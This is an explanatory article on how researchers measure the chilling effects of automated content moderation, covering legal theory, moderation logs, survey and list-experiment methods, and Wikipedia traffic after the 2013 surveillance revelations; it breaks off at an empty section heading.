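# How researchers measure the chilling effects of automated content moderation

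## What is a chilling effect, and why do moderation logs miss it?

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold or alter lawful or rule-abiding speech because they fear a sanction. The term comes from American constitutional law, where the worry was that a vague statute would scare citizens out of saying things it did not forbid. Researchers now also apply it to social media, where the sanctions are milder (a deleted post, a suspended account, lost advertising income) and automated moderation often imposes them. Automated moderation is software that scores content and then removes, hides, labels or refuses to produce it. Platforms keep records of what the software takes down, but a remark that someone decided not to post leaves almost nothing to record, so researchers have had to look for it indirectly.

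Self-censorship is a broader term than "chilling effect" because it covers withholding or altering one's own speech for any reason, and most of the reasons have nothing to do with software. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) reports a survey of 813 people in the United States, 65% of whom said they were afraid to speak freely. The most common reasons were fear of violence (42%), tension with family and friends (37%) and worry about how others would perceive them (33%). Attributing all such self-censorship to content filters would greatly overstate their effect.

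### Fear of punishment and the pull of the norm

*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces the first use of the term to the legal scholar Paul Freund in 1951. The Supreme Court soon took it up. A rough keyword search in *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) found the word in 110 of the 839 Supreme Court cases that mention speech and the First Amendment. The classic example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), about an Alabama libel rule that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics would hold back even true statements because they might be unable to prove them in court or afford to try.

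Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned this reasoning into the theory that most lawyers still use. As Penney summarises it, statutes are vague, courts make mistakes and a defence costs money, so even a person who is sure that a remark is lawful must allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise. A rational speaker drops the remark if the expected loss from such a mistake exceeds what the remark is worth to them. Schauer distinguished this from "benign deterrence", in which a law reduces the conduct it is meant to stop, as when a law against threats leads to fewer threats.

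Penney finds this account too narrow and poorly supported by evidence. People hold back mostly when they are uncertain, and social psychologists have long found that uncertain people look to others for guidance. In a 1930s experiment, Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light, which appears to move, and asked how far it had moved. Their answers varied widely when they were alone but converged in groups of three, and they kept to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone again. Penney argues that someone unsure whether a remark is allowed similarly follows what others seem to do or expect. That person often stays silent, but may instead say something closer to the perceived norm. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a 2025 book, Penney names four factors that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, personal threats,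 and the power of whoever makes the threats.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people change what they say even when they face no formal penalty. In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) asked Americans online for their views on gender and race. Participants who knew that their answers might be published expressed less conservative views. The experiment did not involve a filter, so it provides little evidence of how much moderation adds to this effect.

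Both theories can be true, but they lead researchers to look for different evidence. If Schauer is right, people should speak more freely once a platform makes fewer mistakes or softens its penalties, provided they know about the change. Penney gives more weight to what other people appear to be doing, and expects an ordinary statute or regulation to produce one of the weaker chilling effects. If Penney is right, the speech that remains is also evidence, because some of it will have changed. An earlier law article, *The Conforming Effect*, argued that people under surveillance conform to group norms even without realizing it, which a questionnaire would not detect.

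### From a score to a removal

The simplest automated filters use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, to score each post, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform removes posts that score above a threshold it has chosen, such as 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more rule-breaking posts but also more harmless ones, such as a joke about murdering one's brother or a news report that quotes a slur. As long as the scores of harmless and rule-breaking posts overlap, no threshold can remove all the rule-breaking posts and keep all the harmless ones.

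Instead of removing a post, a platform can hide it or rank it lower, which is called visibility filtering. As *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) notes, this can reduce engagement with a post while leaving it available. Users whose posts are removed may receive a notice that names the rule and offers an appeal, but users whose posts are downranked usually hear nothing and may assume they got no replies because the post was dull.

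Such systems used to have a fairly limited role. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) traces them from spam filters and keyword lists to the pandemic of 2020, when platforms lost many of their human moderators and relied on software instead, a change that proved permanent. York and McSherry work at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. According to the second part of their series, internal documents leaked from Meta early in the decade showed that its terrorism classifiers "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". Researchers in the region still report overzealous moderation five years later.

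Users rarely know what score their post received or where the threshold lies. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* says that platforms have often refused to give details of their systems or have made misleading statements about them. Since both theories treat uncertainty as a cause of chilling effects, this secrecy could plausibly make people more cautious than the filter requires.

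### What a log contains

The European Union runs a public moderation log called the Transparency Database. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts content must give the affected user a statement of reasons when it restricts a post or an account. Online platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to the database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) analysed fields including the dates of the post and the decision, the content type, the violation category, whether software detected the post, and whether software made the decision.

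Even for the posts it covers, the record gives little detail. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, drew 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that in 18 of them no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked the coding. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) found signs that the database's categories match platforms' own rules poorly, although the paper's classifier agreed only modestly with a single human annotator. With records like these, an outsider often cannot tell a correct removal from a wrongful one, in which the content broke no rule.

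Better forms would help with that problem, but the database would still not record speech that people withheld, because each entry describes a restriction on an existing post or account.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers and journalists said that fear of government surveillance had stopped them from having certain conversations. The Court rejected their suit because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was likely to. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky object that the security agency tells nobody whom it intercepts, and that avoiding conversations was itself a harm, whether or not any calls were intercepted. A user who suspects a platform of hiding posts has much the same problem proving it.

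A filter can affect speech in four ways:

- Deterrence: someone who was going to break a rule decides against it, which is what moderation is for.
- Wrongful removal: someone posts a permitted remark and the filter takes it down.
- Lawful speech withheld: someone with a permitted remark never posts it.
- Lawful speech altered or moved: someone posts a blander version, changes a telltale word, or takes the remark to a private chat.

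The last two make up the chilling effect. Wrongful removals appear in a log, mixed with the correct ones. Deterrence and withheld speech show up only as an absence of posts, so a researcher can't determine from a drop in posting alone whether users are posting fewer threats or fewer harmless jokes.

### One remark, 100 people

As a made-up example, suppose 100 people think of posting the same lawful remark on a platform with a filter. Seventy post it, and the filter wrongly removes 2 of those posts. Ten post a softened version. Twenty stay silent, but 8 of them would have said nothing anyway, because they were busy or did not care enough.

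| What happens | People | Entries in the log | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| They post the remark and it stays up | 68 | 0 | The same |
| They post the remark and the filter removes it | 2 | 2 | The remark stays up |
| They post a softened version | 10 | 0 | Up to 10 post the original |
| They stay silent because of the filter | 12 | 0 | They post the remark |
| They stay silent for other reasons | 8 | 0 | The same |

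The log shows 2 removals, but the filter silenced 12 people and made as many as 10 others tone down the remark. The last figure is a maximum because some of those 10 might have toned it down for the sake of their relatives.

The last column of the table is the counterfactual, meaning what the same people would have said had the filter, rule or notice not existed. Any claim about a chilling effect depends on a counterfactual. In a 2025 abstract that LexBlog reprinted, the legal scholar Helen Norton defines a chilling effect as fear leading speakers to express themselves less, or differently, than they would without it. Nobody can observe the same 100 people with and without the filter, so every study needs a substitute for the counterfactual. The choice of substitute also changes the question the study answers. If a platform keeps its filter but stops sending notices, researchers can measure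 the effect of the notices, but the 12 silent people may stay silent. The table also leaves out anyone who speaks up because the filter keeps abuse away.

A moderation log can get shorter as the chilling effect gets worse. If the same filter frightened nobody, 82 to 92 people would post the original remark, depending on how many of the 10 who softened it did so because of the filter. At the same error rate, the filter would wrongly remove between 2 and 3 of their posts on average, instead of 2.

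Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, take this to its limit in a mathematical model. Each person has a level of dissent they would like to express, δ, between 0 and 1, and a boldness, β, which measures how much they mind holding back. An authority, which could be a government or a platform, tolerates dissent up to a level τ and imposes a penalty ψ on anything it observes above that. If it observes everything and punishes all infractions equally, a person whose desired dissent exceeds τ will express it in full only when

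β(δ − τ) > ψ.

If the penalty outweighs the value of speaking freely, the person goes no further than the tolerance, τ. For example, a person with δ = 0.6 and β = 2 who faces a tolerance of 0.2 values speaking freely at 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8. They speak freely if the penalty is 0.5, and the authority records a punishment. If the penalty rises to 1, they retreat to the tolerated level and there is no punishment to record. Daymude and colleagues show that for any population, a harsh enough policy can silence all dissent without punishing anyone.

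The authority in the model punishes only what it means to punish, so there are no wrongful removals. The silence the model predicts is therefore closer to deterrence, at least from the authority's point of view. But a filter that makes mistakes puts a similar expected penalty on permitted remarks, so speakers make the same calculation about those too.

### Whose silence a study can measure

Researchers in this field often use three designs. An interrupted time series compares the level and trend of one series, such as weekly posts, before and after an event with a known date. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a score at which treatment changes, such as the posts that scored 0.81 and 0.79 in the example above.

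Regression discontinuity is a good way to measure how removing a post affects the person who wrote it. Posts scored just above and just below the filter's threshold are nearly alike, so if the people who wrote them behave differently afterwards, the removal is the likely reason. But both groups knew about the filter beforehand, so the comparison can't detect any caution they share. It also leaves out the 12 people who never posted, because they have no posts to score.

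Difference-in-differences can have the same problem, depending on the comparison group. Suppose that after a wave of removals, the moderated users write 10 fewer posts a month, and their unmoderated neighbours write 4 fewer because they saw it happen. Subtracting gives an effect of 6, which understates the true effect of 10 on the moderated users and leaves out the neighbours' 4 lost posts. An effect on people who were not themselves moderated is called a spillover. Randomised trials, such as the two on Nextdoor in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), remove many other sources of bias, but they can also miss a spillover if people in the control group know about the filter and are wary of it.

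The choice of measure further limits which cases of self-censorship a study can count. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026), a study of X, defines self-censorship as deliberately withholding or altering expression to avoid backlash or sanctions. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of Reddit, measures it as a sustained fall in posting after moderation that is steeper than the decline of 95% of users. The Reddit measure could apply to at most 2 of the 100 people in the example. It would also miss a user who kept posting as often but more blandly.

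The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *chilling effect* entry describes a case in which Louisiana's defenders argued that anyone convicted under a bad statute could appeal. Justice Brennan answered that an appeal might protect the defendant but would do nothing for other people who kept quiet in the meantime. Platform appeals have the same limit, because someone who never posted has nothing to appeal.

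An interrupted time series of the whole platform includes the onlookers because it counts everyone's posts. In the example, it would show 80 posts where there would otherwise have been 92, a drop of 12. However, it needs an event with a clear date, and anything else that happened that week can distort the result. A simple count also treats the 10 softened posts as unchanged, and it would treat any of the 12 missing remarks that moved to a private chat as unsaid.

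## What can surveys show about speech people hold back?

The simplest way to find out why someone held back a remark is to ask them. Researchers ask directly about past self-censorship, use scenarios to ask how people would react to a threat, and run experiments that remind some respondents that somebody may be watching. Unlike a moderation log, a survey can reach people who have never posted anything. But the answers depend on what respondents remember, what they are willing to admit, and what they believe about a system they can't see.

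### Asking about past silence

Direct questions tend to produce large percentages, such as the 65% of Calvert's respondents who were afraid to speak freely. These percentages measure how many people are affected, but not how much speech is lost. Suppose two platforms are the same size, and 30% of users on each held something back in the past year. If each of those users dropped a single post on the first platform and one a week on the second, the second lost 52 times as many posts, but a yes-or-no question would give 30% for both. Asking how many posts people dropped would help only if they remembered, and a joke someone abandoned after ten seconds is easy to forget.

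A "yes" can also reflect fears unrelated to moderation. The Independent's *The 'Spiral of Silence'* describes a 2014 survey of 1,801 American adults about Edward Snowden's revelations of government surveillance, a topic that split the public almost evenly. Frequent users of Facebook and Twitter were less likely to share their opinions even face to face if they felt that their online friends disagreed. The article's title refers to people's tendency to suppress a view when they believe that most others disagree with it. Deadly Disinformation's *The Silencing Effect*, a campaign report that draws on a survey of more than 4,000 social media users, attributes self-censorship to fear of the consequences and exhaustion from abuse.

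Some people report more self-censorship after a platform loosens its moderation. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful content in January 2025. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, and its partners then surveyed about 7,000 users of Meta's platforms, who reported more hateful content and more self-censorship. One in six said they had been the target of gender-based or sexual violence on the platforms, according to 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy*. The respondents were 50 years old on average. The organisers recruited them through their own emails and social media posts for a campaign called Make Meta Safe, so people who disliked the change had more reason to answer. The survey is decent evidence that looser moderation silences some people, but it can't show whether Meta's users as a whole said less.

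### A British scale

A 2025 survey of 548 UK residents used a 12-item Chilling Effect Scale, which the researcher adapted from earlier questionnaires on the spiral of silence and on politics in social media. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with statements about their willingness to speak out when they disagree with a political post, their tendency to stay silent, their readiness to express political views even if the government might respond, and their worry about government punishment. The context was the UK's Online Safety Act and older laws under which prosecutors had charged people over social media posts.

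| Political orientation | People | Willingness to speak out | Tendency to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 48 | 3.31 | 2.43 |
| Liberal | 236 | 2.92 | 2.67 |
| Moderate | 100 | 3.06 | 2.68 |
| Conservative | 116 | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| Non-political | 32 | 2.16 | 3.10 |
| Preferred not to say | 16 | 1.90 | 3.83 |

The biggest gap was between people with a declared political position and people without one. Conservatives were somewhat more inclined than liberals to stay silent, but also slightly more willing to speak out. Political orientation accounted for only about 8% of the variation in willingness to speak and 6% of the variation in silence. Women were less willing to speak out than men (2.62 against 3.12).

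The 16 people who would not tell the researcher their politics also scored highest for silence. The group is tiny, but it points to a general problem. If people who keep quiet online also tend to avoid surveys or skip sensitive questions, surveys will understate self-censorship.

Fear of the government seems to have played a fairly modest part in people's silence. Respondents leaned slightly towards saying they were not worried about punishment, with average scores of 2.61 among men and 2.65 among women against a midpoint of 3. Each extra point of worry went with a 0.16-point increase in the tendency to stay silent, after allowing for people's appetite for risk. Worry and risk-taking together explained about 20% of the variation in silence. A similar analysis explained 59% of the variation in willingness to speak out, but its main predictor appears to be readiness to express views despite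 government consequences, which is nearly the same as willingness to speak out.

Participants also read two real posts whose writers the authorities had questioned. In one, a journalist glorified the violence of a banned terrorist organisation, and in the other, a Facebook user disparaged immigrants. Participants rated how threatening, harmful, persuasive and hateful each post was. Liberals were more sensitive to harm than conservatives (3.75 against 3.22). These ratings measure what people think of other people's posts, not what they have stopped themselves from posting. A supporter of the law would also regard someone's decision not to glorify a terrorist attack as deterrence rather than a chilling effect.

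The scale mostly measures fear of the state. Its questions about speaking up in a disagreement probably also measure fear of other users, but it doesn't separately measure fear of a platform's filter, and the researcher lists algorithmic moderation as a subject for future work. The survey can't establish that the Online Safety Act caused any of the silence, because nobody asked the same people the same questions before the Act. The researcher recruited participants through Facebook, X, LinkedIn and Reddit, so people who had already given up on social media had little chance of taking part. Among participants, 91% placed themselves somewhere on the political spectrum.

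### Imagining a threat

A scenario study describes an event and asks people how they would react to it. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) described several such events to 1,212 people in March 2014. They were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were younger than American internet users in general. The survey never mentioned chilling effects and included checks that people were paying attention.

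Penney's survey scenarios included a vague law against cyberbullying with harsh penalties, government surveillance of online activity, and the respondent personally receiving a legal notice about something they had posted. Penney also asked a few questions about surveillance by an internet company and about a friend who posts that they have received a legal notice.

| Imagined event | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | More careful about what they say | Less likely to share content they made |
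|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 81% | 72% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% | 60% |
| Friend's legal notice | – | 76% | – |
| Law against cyberbullying | 39% | 69% | 34% |
| Company surveillance | – | 61% | – |

The share of people who appear to be chilled depends heavily on how the question is worded. Under the cyberbullying law, 39% of respondents said they would be less likely to speak about certain topics, but 69% said they would be more careful. Penney takes the higher figures for carefulness as a sign that chilling effects are often subtle, with people choosing their words instead of falling silent. That may be right, but respondents can also easily agree that they would be "more careful," and this could mean leaving out an insult that the law was meant to stop.

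The ranking of the scenarios is more reliable than the percentages, because the same people answered the same questions about the notice, the surveillance and the law, so a general habit of overstating one's caution would raise all three. The personal notice ranked above the law on every measure in the table. This fits Penney's later argument that an ordinary statute is one of the weaker sources of chilling effects, and suggests that telling users about a removal could make them more cautious than a rule they have only heard of. But the notice in the scenario carried a legal threat, while a platform's notice usually puts only a post or an account at risk, so the 75% probably overstates the effect of an ordinary removal.

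The friend scenario bears on the problem of spillovers. In the survey, 76% of respondents said they would be more careful about what they said if they heard that a friend had received a notice, against 81% if they received one themselves. If people behaved this way, a study that compared the targets of notices with their friends would find a difference of only 5 percentage points and miss most of the effect. However, the friend's notice was about illegal downloading, so some of the 77% who said they would search more carefully after hearing about it may have meant only that they would stop looking for pirated films. Penney acknowledges that the subject of the notice could explain this result.

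Penney also asked what people would do if they thought the notice was mistaken. Only 34% said they would challenge it, while 36% would not and 30% didn't know. Of those who would not or didn't know, 81% cited the cost of a legal challenge, 66% the time it would take and 53% a wish to avoid trouble. Yet people with higher incomes were no more likely to say they would challenge a notice. Familiarity with internet law was a much better predictor than income. The reason people gave most often therefore did not match the pattern in their answers, which is a problem for anyone who relies on surveys to discover motives.

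A few results pointed away from a chilling effect. While 70% of respondents said they would be unlikely to repost content targeted by a notice, 15% said they would be likely to. Women were also slightly less likely than men to say that the cyberbullying law would reduce their sharing. Penney reads this as a hint that such a law could encourage women to share more. Danielle Citron and Penney later tested this idea in a survey on harassment law.

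All of these answers are predictions. Penney notes that in privacy research, what people report in surveys does not always match what they do, and that overly abstract hypothetical questions widen the gap. The scenarios were short and concrete for this reason. Even so, the answers could overstate the chilling effect, because someone filling in a questionnaire has time to picture the legal threat and has nothing they badly want to say. The same person might be angry about the news when they actually post, and not be thinking about the law. The answers could also understate the effect, since it is easy to overestimate how willing you would be to speak under a real threat.

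### Automated copyright notices

Penney's *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019) studied something closer to automated moderation, the notices that copyright owners send under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to demand the removal of material they say infringes their rights. Software now sends millions of these notices every day. Penney surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 people, an improvement on Mechanical Turk, and separately examined 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received notices.

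The survey suggested that a notice may discourage people from a range of online activities besides the one it concerns, and that women and poorer people are probably more affected. Telling people about their legal rights reduced the effect. If that holds up in practice, some of the caution comes from misunderstanding, which fits Schauer's theory, and platforms could reduce it cheaply by explaining what users are still allowed to do.

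The study of blogs and accounts complements the survey because it covers real notices. Google and Twitter effectively processed the vast majority of the notices they received, so the system was probably working for copyright owners. The accounts show what happened to the targets of notices, while the survey measures what a broader group of people feel or expect to do. To link the two, researchers would have to ask the account owners what they had stopped posting and why.

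### Reminding people that someone is watching

In an experiment, researchers don't have to ask people to predict the effect of a threat. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes a study that Stoycheff, a journalism professor, published in 2016 on how government surveillance interacts with the spiral of silence on Facebook.

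According to Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, 255 participants saw a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq. Some had first seen a reminder that the government monitors what people do online. Participants reported how willing they were to express an opinion on the post and what they thought other people's opinions were. Stoycheff could compare the people who saw the reminder with those who did not, so nobody had to say whether surveillance made them more cautious.

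The effect depended on what participants thought of surveillance. According to Quartz's *Research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse*, people who considered it necessary for national security, and felt they had nothing to hide, spoke up only when they believed they were in the majority. People who merely tolerated surveillance reacted the same way, but less strongly. Most participants belonged to one of these two groups.

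This result fits Penney's account of chilling effects better than Schauer's. An opinion about airstrikes is just as lawful when few people share it, so someone who worried only about the law would have little reason to check what everyone else thought. An average can also hide the effect. Suppose a reminder made 10% more of the people who think they are in the majority speak, and 10% more of those who think they are in the minority stay silent. If the two groups were the same size, the total amount of speech would not change, but the discussion would become more one-sided.

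The evidence is thin, though. Splitting the 255 people by whether they saw the reminder and by three attitudes to surveillance leaves an average of about 43 per group, before separating those who felt they were in the majority from those who did not. Stoycheff told Quartz that "a lot more work needs to be done" before anyone could draw firm conclusions about free speech. The experiment by Morales and Samahita nine years later somewhat supports the general idea, although the threat there was publication, not government monitoring.

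A reminder is also a weak substitute for surveillance itself. After Snowden's leaks in 2013, many people in the comparison group would have known about government monitoring without a reminder. If that knowledge had already made them cautious, both groups would share the caution and the comparison would not detect it. An experiment that reminded half of a platform's users about its filter would have the same flaw. It would measure only the reminder's added effect, so finding none could mean either that nobody minds the filter or that everyone was already thinking about it.

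### People who think their posts are hidden

Visibility filtering, which users often call "shadowbanning", is hard to study with surveys because the people it affects may not know about it. In *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (2022), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, found that nearly one in ten US social media users believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* gives the figure as 9.2% over the previous year, including 8.1% of Facebook users and 4.1% of Twitter users. These people most often attributed it to their political views (39%), followed by their positions on social issues (29%).

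Many more people think that platforms censor somebody. In June 2020, Pew Research Center (2020) found that 73% of American adults, and 90% of Republicans, thought it very or somewhat likely that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable. The two surveys asked different questions more than a year apart, so the gap between 9% and 73% is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a study limited to people who think they have been moderated would leave out most of those who have reason to be wary.

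In CDT's survey, men, Republicans, Hispanic people and people who are not cisgender were more likely than others to believe that a platform had hidden their posts. Platforms may hide more posts from these groups, or these groups may be quicker to suspect it when a post gets no replies. A survey of users can't distinguish between these explanations. Later research has the same problem. University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes a study of marginalised users who believed that platforms were restricting their posts, while Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook distanced themselves from the practice or denied it existed.

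Individual accounts have the same weakness. Daily Dot's *Report says shadowbanning is real—and it's suppressing sex workers* covers *Posting Into the Void*, a 2020 report on sex workers and activists by the collective Hacking//Hustling, whose members studied their own community. The journalist, who also posts sex work content, had seen engagement fall since June and suspected that Twitter was showing the posts to fewer followers. The suspicion is reasonable, but a change in what followers wanted to read would have looked much the same to the journalist.

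A user who wrongly thinks a platform hides posts about abortion may stop writing about the subject, just as they might if they were right. A user who doesn't notice that their posts are hidden has no reason to hold back. Beliefs are therefore the right thing to measure for explaining silence, but not for counting hidden posts. A more accurate filter would do little for users who fear something the platform isn't doing, but clear information about its decisions might help.

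Surveys about online speech generally include questions about governments, platforms or other users, but seldom mention AI moderation by name. Answers to a question about AI moderation would need careful interpretation, because users often don't know whether software or a person removed a post. EU law requires platforms to disclose this in a statement of reasons, but users would have to read the statement and remember it. The question might therefore measure what people think of AI more than how a filter affected them. A better approach would be to describe the same removal to everyone, tell half of them that software made the decision and the other half that a person did, and compare what the two groups expect to do next.

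### Hiding the answer in a list

Some people may not want to admit that they censor themselves, especially if the remark they held back was unpopular. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing which statements are true of them. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I follow a sports team" and "I have watched a film on my phone", and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with a fifth statement added: "In the past month I decided not to post something because I thought the platform would remove it."

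Suppose the first group reports 2.10 true statements on average and the second group reports 2.42. The groups should be alike apart from the extra statement, so it accounts for the difference:

2.42 − 2.10 = 0.32.

This implies that about 32% of people held something back for that reason, although the researchers can't tell which people.

The price of this privacy is a much less precise estimate. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of true statements, the standard error of the difference is

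√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be from 23% to 41%. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points, and the list experiment would need roughly 37,000 people to match it. If the direct question gave 25%, the researchers could not be confident that the 7-point gap came from people hiding the truth. Comparisons between groups are even less precise. With 500 men and 500 women seeing each list, the margin on the difference between the sexes would be about 18 points.

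The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they treat the other four. Someone for whom all five are true would reveal the sensitive one by answering "five" and might say "four" instead, which would lower the estimate. Researchers therefore try to choose four harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. The list helps only with reluctance to admit something. Respondents who have forgotten the post, or who wrongly blame the platform for their silence, will make the same mistake on a list as in answer to a direct question.

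### What other methods can't ask

None of these surveys has a baseline without moderation. Nearly everyone who uses a large platform has only known it with some kind of filter, so respondents have to imagine what they would say without one. They might picture the same friendly discussion with fewer removals, when there could be more spam and abuse and fewer discussions they wanted to join. Asking the same people the same questions before and after a rule change would help, but it would measure the effect of changing the rule, not the effect of having a filter at all.

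Surveys can ask people why they stayed silent, which is hard to learn any other way. In the earlier example, the filter silenced only 12 of the 20 silent people, but all 20 look the same to anyone watching the platform. Even imperfect answers would help to distinguish fear of a filter from fear of a relative, though stated reasons have limits, as Penney's respondents showed when they blamed costs.

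The other advantage of surveys is that they can reach a wider range of people, but only if researchers recruit respondents outside the platform and outside campaigns about it. The survey behind University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* had a representative sample of around 13,500 people aged 16 to 69 in ten countries, who answered in October and November 2024. A sample like this could include people who read but never post, whom a study of posting records would miss. Respondents generally preferred some moderation, and only 20% thought it was sometimes necessary to be rude on social media to get an opinion across. The questions were about attitudes, though, and a person can support a filter and still be nervous about it.

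Surveys can also help researchers interpret records of behaviour. Penney, for example, studied traffic to Wikipedia pages on various topics and had people rate how sensitive those topics were.

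## What did web traffic show after the 2013 surveillance revelations?

On 6 June 2013, The Guardian and The Washington Post published the first stories about PRISM, a programme the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to collect data from technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook. The stories drew on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the agency. The surveillance was years old, but most people had known little about it. Because much of the public learned at about the same time that the government might see what they read and searched for, researchers could compare web traffic before and after the news.

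In 1978, Schauer admitted that the theory of chilling effects rested on assumptions about behaviour that were "most likely unprovable". The web traffic studies became a model for measuring these effects because they used public data on what people did, rather than relying on people to remember or predict their own caution. Reading an encyclopedia article about dirty bombs is also lawful, so a fall in readers is easier to interpret than a fall in posts, some of which might have broken a rule.

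In March 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and argued that surveillance was scaring readers away. A judge dismissed the case that October because the foundation had not shown standing to sue. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, offered traffic figures as the objective evidence of harm that such cases lacked. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, went further and argued that the research let governments move on from asking whether surveillance has a chilling effect to deciding what to do about it, though the evidence is weaker than this claim suggests.

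### Forty-eight articles about terrorism

Penney started with a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. In the list's terrorism category, 48 keywords had a suitable article on the English Wikipedia. Some were alarming, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and others were ordinary, such as "Nigeria" and "pirates". Penney used the list to avoid picking topics by hand, so the method did not require readers to know about the list. The 48 articles received more than 81 million views over the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014. Each page load counts as a view, so one person reading an article five times counts as five views.

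To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney had 415 people on Mechanical Turk rate each one from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 1.95 for the likelihood of getting into trouble if the government found out, 2.01 for privacy sensitivity and 2.00 for the likelihood of deleting one's browser history afterwards. The average was higher, at 2.62, for the likelihood of avoiding the topic if the government was monitoring people online. Penney takes this as a sign that awareness of surveillance changes what people are willing to read.

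However, the midpoint of the scale is 3, so the average rater leaned towards not avoiding these topics. Only seven of the 48 topics scored above 3, the highest being improvised explosive devices (3.46), dirty bombs (3.45) and car bombs (3.40). Nigeria scored 2.07. A low average doesn't rule out a big effect. If a quarter of people answered 5 and everyone else averaged 1.83, the mean would still be 2.62, and a quarter of readers might stop viewing the articles. But the averages don't show whether such a minority existed, and the raters may not have resembled Wikipedia's readers.

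The simplest test compares average monthly views before and after the revelations. They fell from 2,775,709 to 2,249,095. Penney reports this as a drop of 19.5%, although the printed averages give 19.0%. Comparing averages does not account for any existing trend in traffic. If views had been falling steadily since 2012, the later average would be lower even without the revelations.

### Separating a sudden drop from a trend

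An interrupted time series deals with this by fitting one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it. The equation is

Y = b0 + b1(time) + b2(after the event) + b3(change in slope) + error.

- Y is the total number of views in a given month.
- b0 is the level at the start of the series.
- b1 is the number of views gained or lost per month before the event. "Time" counts the months from 1 to 32.
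- b2 is the sudden change in level at the event. "After the event" is 0 up to May 2013 and 1 from June onwards.
- b3 is the amount by which the monthly gain or loss changes afterwards. Its variable is 0 up to May 2013 and then counts 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- The error is whatever the lines fail to explain, such as a month of unusual news.

For all 48 articles together, Penney estimated that monthly views started at about 2.35 million and rose by 47,038 a month until the revelations, when they suddenly dropped by 995,085. The estimated monthly gain then shrank by 35,518, but a change of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

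June 2013 was month 18. If the old trend had continued, the articles would have had about 2.35 million + (18 × 47,038) ≈ 3.20 million views that month. Subtracting the drop and one month of the change in slope gives about 2.17 million. The study extends the old trend past May 2013 to estimate how much people would have read the articles if the surveillance stories had never appeared.

The articles had 2,960,778 views in May 2013, so the drop of 995,085 was about a third of the traffic. The drop is nearly twice the difference between the two averages because views had been rising, and the model measures the drop from the level the earlier trend predicted. The estimate depends on the assumption that this trend would have continued. If it had, the articles would have had about 3.86 million views in August 2014, over 60% more than in January 2012, which is a lot of growth to expect for articles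 on terrorism.

The fall in monthly views could reflect readers' fear, but it could also reflect the end of a temporary surge in interest. In a Reuters summary that Common Dreams (2016) quotes, monthly views rose from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before the revelations, then fell back to 2.2 million within two months. They later dipped below 2.0 million before recovering somewhat. Most of the fall therefore returned traffic to its earlier low.

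### The effect of one article

The article on Hamas had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, two months when Israel and Hamas were fighting, but averaged 71,912 in other months. Penney refitted the lines without this article. The sudden drop shrank to 693,617 views, or 24% of the May total for the remaining 47 articles. The trend now reversed, from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092.

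Penney bases the suggestion of a long-term, possibly permanent chilling effect on this reversal. Removing the Hamas article is reasonable, since a war in the second-last month of the series would pull the later trend line upwards. But the evidence for a lasting effect appears only when that one article out of 48 is removed. The evidence for a sudden drop is stronger because the drop appears with or without the article.

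Penney suggests that views may have surged because people wanted to know about the war badly enough to ignore any worry about surveillance. Alternatively, the war may have attracted unusual readers who had never been worried, and their visits may have hidden a drop in visits from others. Total views can't show which explanation is right.

### Comparing the drop with other articles

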